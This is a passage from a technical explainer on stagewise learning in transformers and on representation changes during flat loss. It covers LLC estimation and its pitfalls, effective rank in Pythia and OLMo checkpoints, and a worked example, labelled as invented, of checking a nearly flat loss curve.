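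Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC briefly stopped changing. The stages of a language model with 3 million parameters matched changes that they measured separately:

| Steps | Change in the language model |
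|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common short phrases and starts to use token positions |
| 6,500–17,000 (two stages) | It forms the attention heads that let it continue a repeated sequence |

In the second of these periods, the heads that would later work together began to share information before their attention patterns or the model's outputs measurably changed. In the last stage of training, Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change that matched the LLC. They regard the link between the LLC and the model's structure as a correlation, not an established cause.

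The second transformer learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. From step 40,000 to 320,000, its LLC fell while it kept improving on typical inputs. During part of this period, it got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero. A network's LLC can therefore fall while the network becomes both simpler and less reliable on unusual inputs.

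The LLC is hard to apply to plateaus mainly because it is defined only at a minimum, while an early plateau usually lies near a saddle point. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also ties the interpretation of the estimate to local minima. Near a saddle point, sampling can find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which can even make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable values throughout training by keeping the samples close to the checkpoint, but those values aren't necessarily correct.

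LLC estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for the same trained model changed systematically with γ. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the standard sampler can give plausible but wrong curves without warning, whereas a version that adapts its step sizes fails visibly when the steps are too large. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports estimates in the hundreds for Pythia models with millions to billions of parameters, and describes these estimates as unrealistic. The shape of an LLC curve is reliable only if it persists when β, γ and the step size are changed.

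### Evidence from language-model checkpoints

Even slow changes can look abrupt when checkpoints are far apart. This limits the most recent study, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), which covers Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo2 and OLMo3. Of its 27 Pythia checkpoints, 11 come from the first 512 steps, but those after step 3,000 are 10,000 steps apart. For the first training stage of OLMo3, the largest gap is 512,000 steps.

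Baherwani and colleagues (2026) found jumps between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints when models had to copy, complete patterns, or work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Once a model's top answer was right, it stayed right. The total loss of these models fell smoothly throughout, so the evidence concerns single abilities.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured the overall shape of the representation in OLMo-2 and Pythia models. One of their measures is the effective rank:

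effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the activations' variance along the i-th principal direction. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. Rotation and uniform rescaling leave this number unchanged.

The effective rank first fell, during the early collapse that Gopalani and Hu also observed. It then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again as variance became concentrated in fewer directions. During the growth phase, the models' outputs came to resemble the statistics of short phrases in the training data. Accuracy on factual questions rose mainly during the later concentration phase, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases. So a rising or falling rank is not in itself a sign of progress. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model seemed to go through further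 growth and concentration late in training.

These results show that a representation can reverse direction while the loss curve stays smooth. They don't show representation change at a flat loss, because the loss kept falling almost all the time. The study is also observational, so it doesn't establish that the change in rank caused the better answers.

### How far the small-initialization theory applies

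Language models violate nearly every assumption behind the solvable networks. They train on cross-entropy, start from ordinary initial weights and have tens of thousands of possible outputs. Silent alignment of the whole kernel would require extremely small initial weights even if the strongest pattern were only ten times as strong as the weakest, and word frequencies differ by far more than that. Within 900 training steps, the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues had learned which tokens tend to follow which others.

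Deep linear networks provably have no bad local minima under squared error, but Huang and Deng point out that the proof does not hold for cross-entropy. Networks deeper than three layers can also have saddle points with no direction of negative curvature, which are harder to escape. Whether training shifts sharply from lazy to rich depends on the model.

Other theories may suit language models better. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced their phases without assuming tiny weights, in simple models with cross-entropy loss, very unequal token frequencies and a representation with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. The stages in which the LLC falls are harder to explain. Deep linear networks learn increasingly complex functions, and Hoogland and colleagues note that existing theories don't account for simplification during training.

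Useful features can form before they affect the loss much, and that basic point carries over to language models. The formulas for the length of a plateau don't carry over, so they shouldn't be used to predict when a language model's loss will drop.

### Stopping, choosing and testing checkpoints

Flat training loss alone is a weak reason to stop training, as grokking shows. But there is no general rule for how long to continue, and continuing can make the features worse. In ordinary language-model pretraining, most benchmark scores probably stop changing when the loss does. Du and colleagues found that models with the same data, tokenizer and architecture had nearly equal scores on 12 benchmarks when their losses were equal, whatever their size. The rank correlation between loss and score was between −0.80 and −0.996. The checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart and covered a wide range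 of losses, so the study doesn't rule out changes in individual abilities while the loss stays within a narrow band.

The checkpoint with the lowest average loss may be less robust than an earlier one. This would have been true of the linear-rule transformer, which kept improving on typical inputs after it had become worse on large ones. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, one-layer models reached perfect accuracy on familiar lengths but failed on longer numbers. The remedy is to test candidate checkpoints on the kinds of input the model is meant for.

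Schaeffer and colleagues mention the worry that models might acquire dangerous abilities without warning. The checkpoint studies here tested only harmless abilities, but their results are relevant to safety evaluations. An ability can appear between two neighbouring checkpoints, and at different times for different seeds, so an evaluation result for one checkpoint may not hold for a later one or for a second run, even if the loss has stayed flat. Continuous scores can reveal gradual improvement that a pass mark hides, but they won't always give a warning. In the Pythia models, the probability of the right answer barely moved before the jump.

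### One curve, checked step by step

Suppose a language model's loss falls from 2.310 at step 20,000 to 2.303 at step 40,000. All figures in this example are invented.

| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| State the band and the noise | The loss falls by 0.3%, measured on the same million held-out tokens with a standard error of 0.0005 | The loss is flat within 1%, but the fall is real |
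| Split the loss by kind of token | On closing brackets, 1% of all tokens, it falls from 2.0 to 0.9; on the rest it rises by 0.004 | The average hides opposite changes |
| Change the metric | The typical probability of the right bracket rises from 14% to 41%, but the chance of five right in a row only from 0.005% to 1.1% | An exact-match test would have missed most of the progress |
| Look for rotation and rescaling | Correlation between the two checkpoints' activations is 0.6, CKA is 0.98 and the activations' size is unchanged | Much of the change is rotation, but CKA could miss weak directions |
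| Fit a probe for nesting depth | Held-out accuracy rises from 41% to 74%; it is 38% on the untrained network and 25% with shuffled labels | The features now contain more usable information about nesting |
| Repeat with the same window and measures | Four of five new seeds show the same pattern, at different steps | The result doesn't depend on one lucky run |
| Intervene | Inserting the later attention maps into the earlier checkpoint lowers its bracket loss from 2.0 to 1.1 | Most of the gain comes from where the model attends |

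The observer can conclude that the model learned to keep track of brackets while its loss was nearly flat. But this is no reason to expect the total loss to drop soon, since even if the bracket loss fell from 0.9 to zero, the total would fall by only another 0.009.
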